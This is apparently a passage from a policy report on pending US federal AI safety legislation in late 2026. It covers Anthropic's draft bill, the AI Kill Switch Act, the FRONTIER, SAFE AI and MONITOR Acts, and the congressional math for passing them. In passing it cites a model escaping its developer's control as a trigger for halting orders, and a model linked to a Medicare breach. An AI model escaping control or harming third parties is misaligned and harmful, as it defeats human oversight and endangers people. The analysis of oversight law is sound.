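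Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in the autumn, would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

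Under such a law, Lutnick could not have sent the June letter without first showing a judge the evidence. That step could be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The threshold may be the bigger obstacle. In the hospital case, Commerce would have to prove, before anyone had used the model against a hospital, that financial damage or casualties on that scale were imminent.

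Anthropic based the draft on a framework that covers only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Independent evaluators would assess these developers and report any imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours. The developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Anthropic has an interest in making it hard to halt a model, and the draft would also override some state laws. Still, its requirement for a judge addresses the worry about political misuse better than a promise of restraint would.

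### Where the federal bills stand in December 2026

No federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before release, and none creates an emergency power designed for AI. Congress has several proposals for both.

| Proposal | Stage | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Compulsory Energy Department testing | No deployment without taking part |
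| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | None | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; revised in November | Independent evaluation | Commerce could block dangerous models, in the revised version |
| American AI Security Act | In a House committee | NSA review of 30 to 60 days | Deployment would generally depend on following its recommendations |
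| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Testing by government evaluators | Commerce could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Approval | No release without approval |

The oldest of these, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is also one of the most far-reaching. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Energy Department would submit a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. It would also provide options for dealing with artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".

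The AI Kill Switch Act would apply mostly after an AI system is released. The largest developers would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast reports that penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill would also require companies to preserve forensic records, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. Those records would help a victim whose own logs have expired.

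The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it. ARI criticised the original version for letting developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models, and for overriding state laws before the federal system was ready. In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not signed on to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she might go ahead without him.

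Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest texts. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. This might have brought the model behind the Medicare breach under review. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

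The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, is the only one of those three with support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, routine testing would begin around September 2028.

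Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues remark that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Unlike the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent organisations. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework that goes further by requiring public charters for AI companies and federal approval for high-risk systems. She has not introduced it as a bill, and it does not yet define an "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

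Republican and Democratic negotiators in the Senate have discussed a narrower arrangement. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their models. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

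Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Meanwhile, on 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

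The president is the larger obstacle. In September Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House to override a veto.
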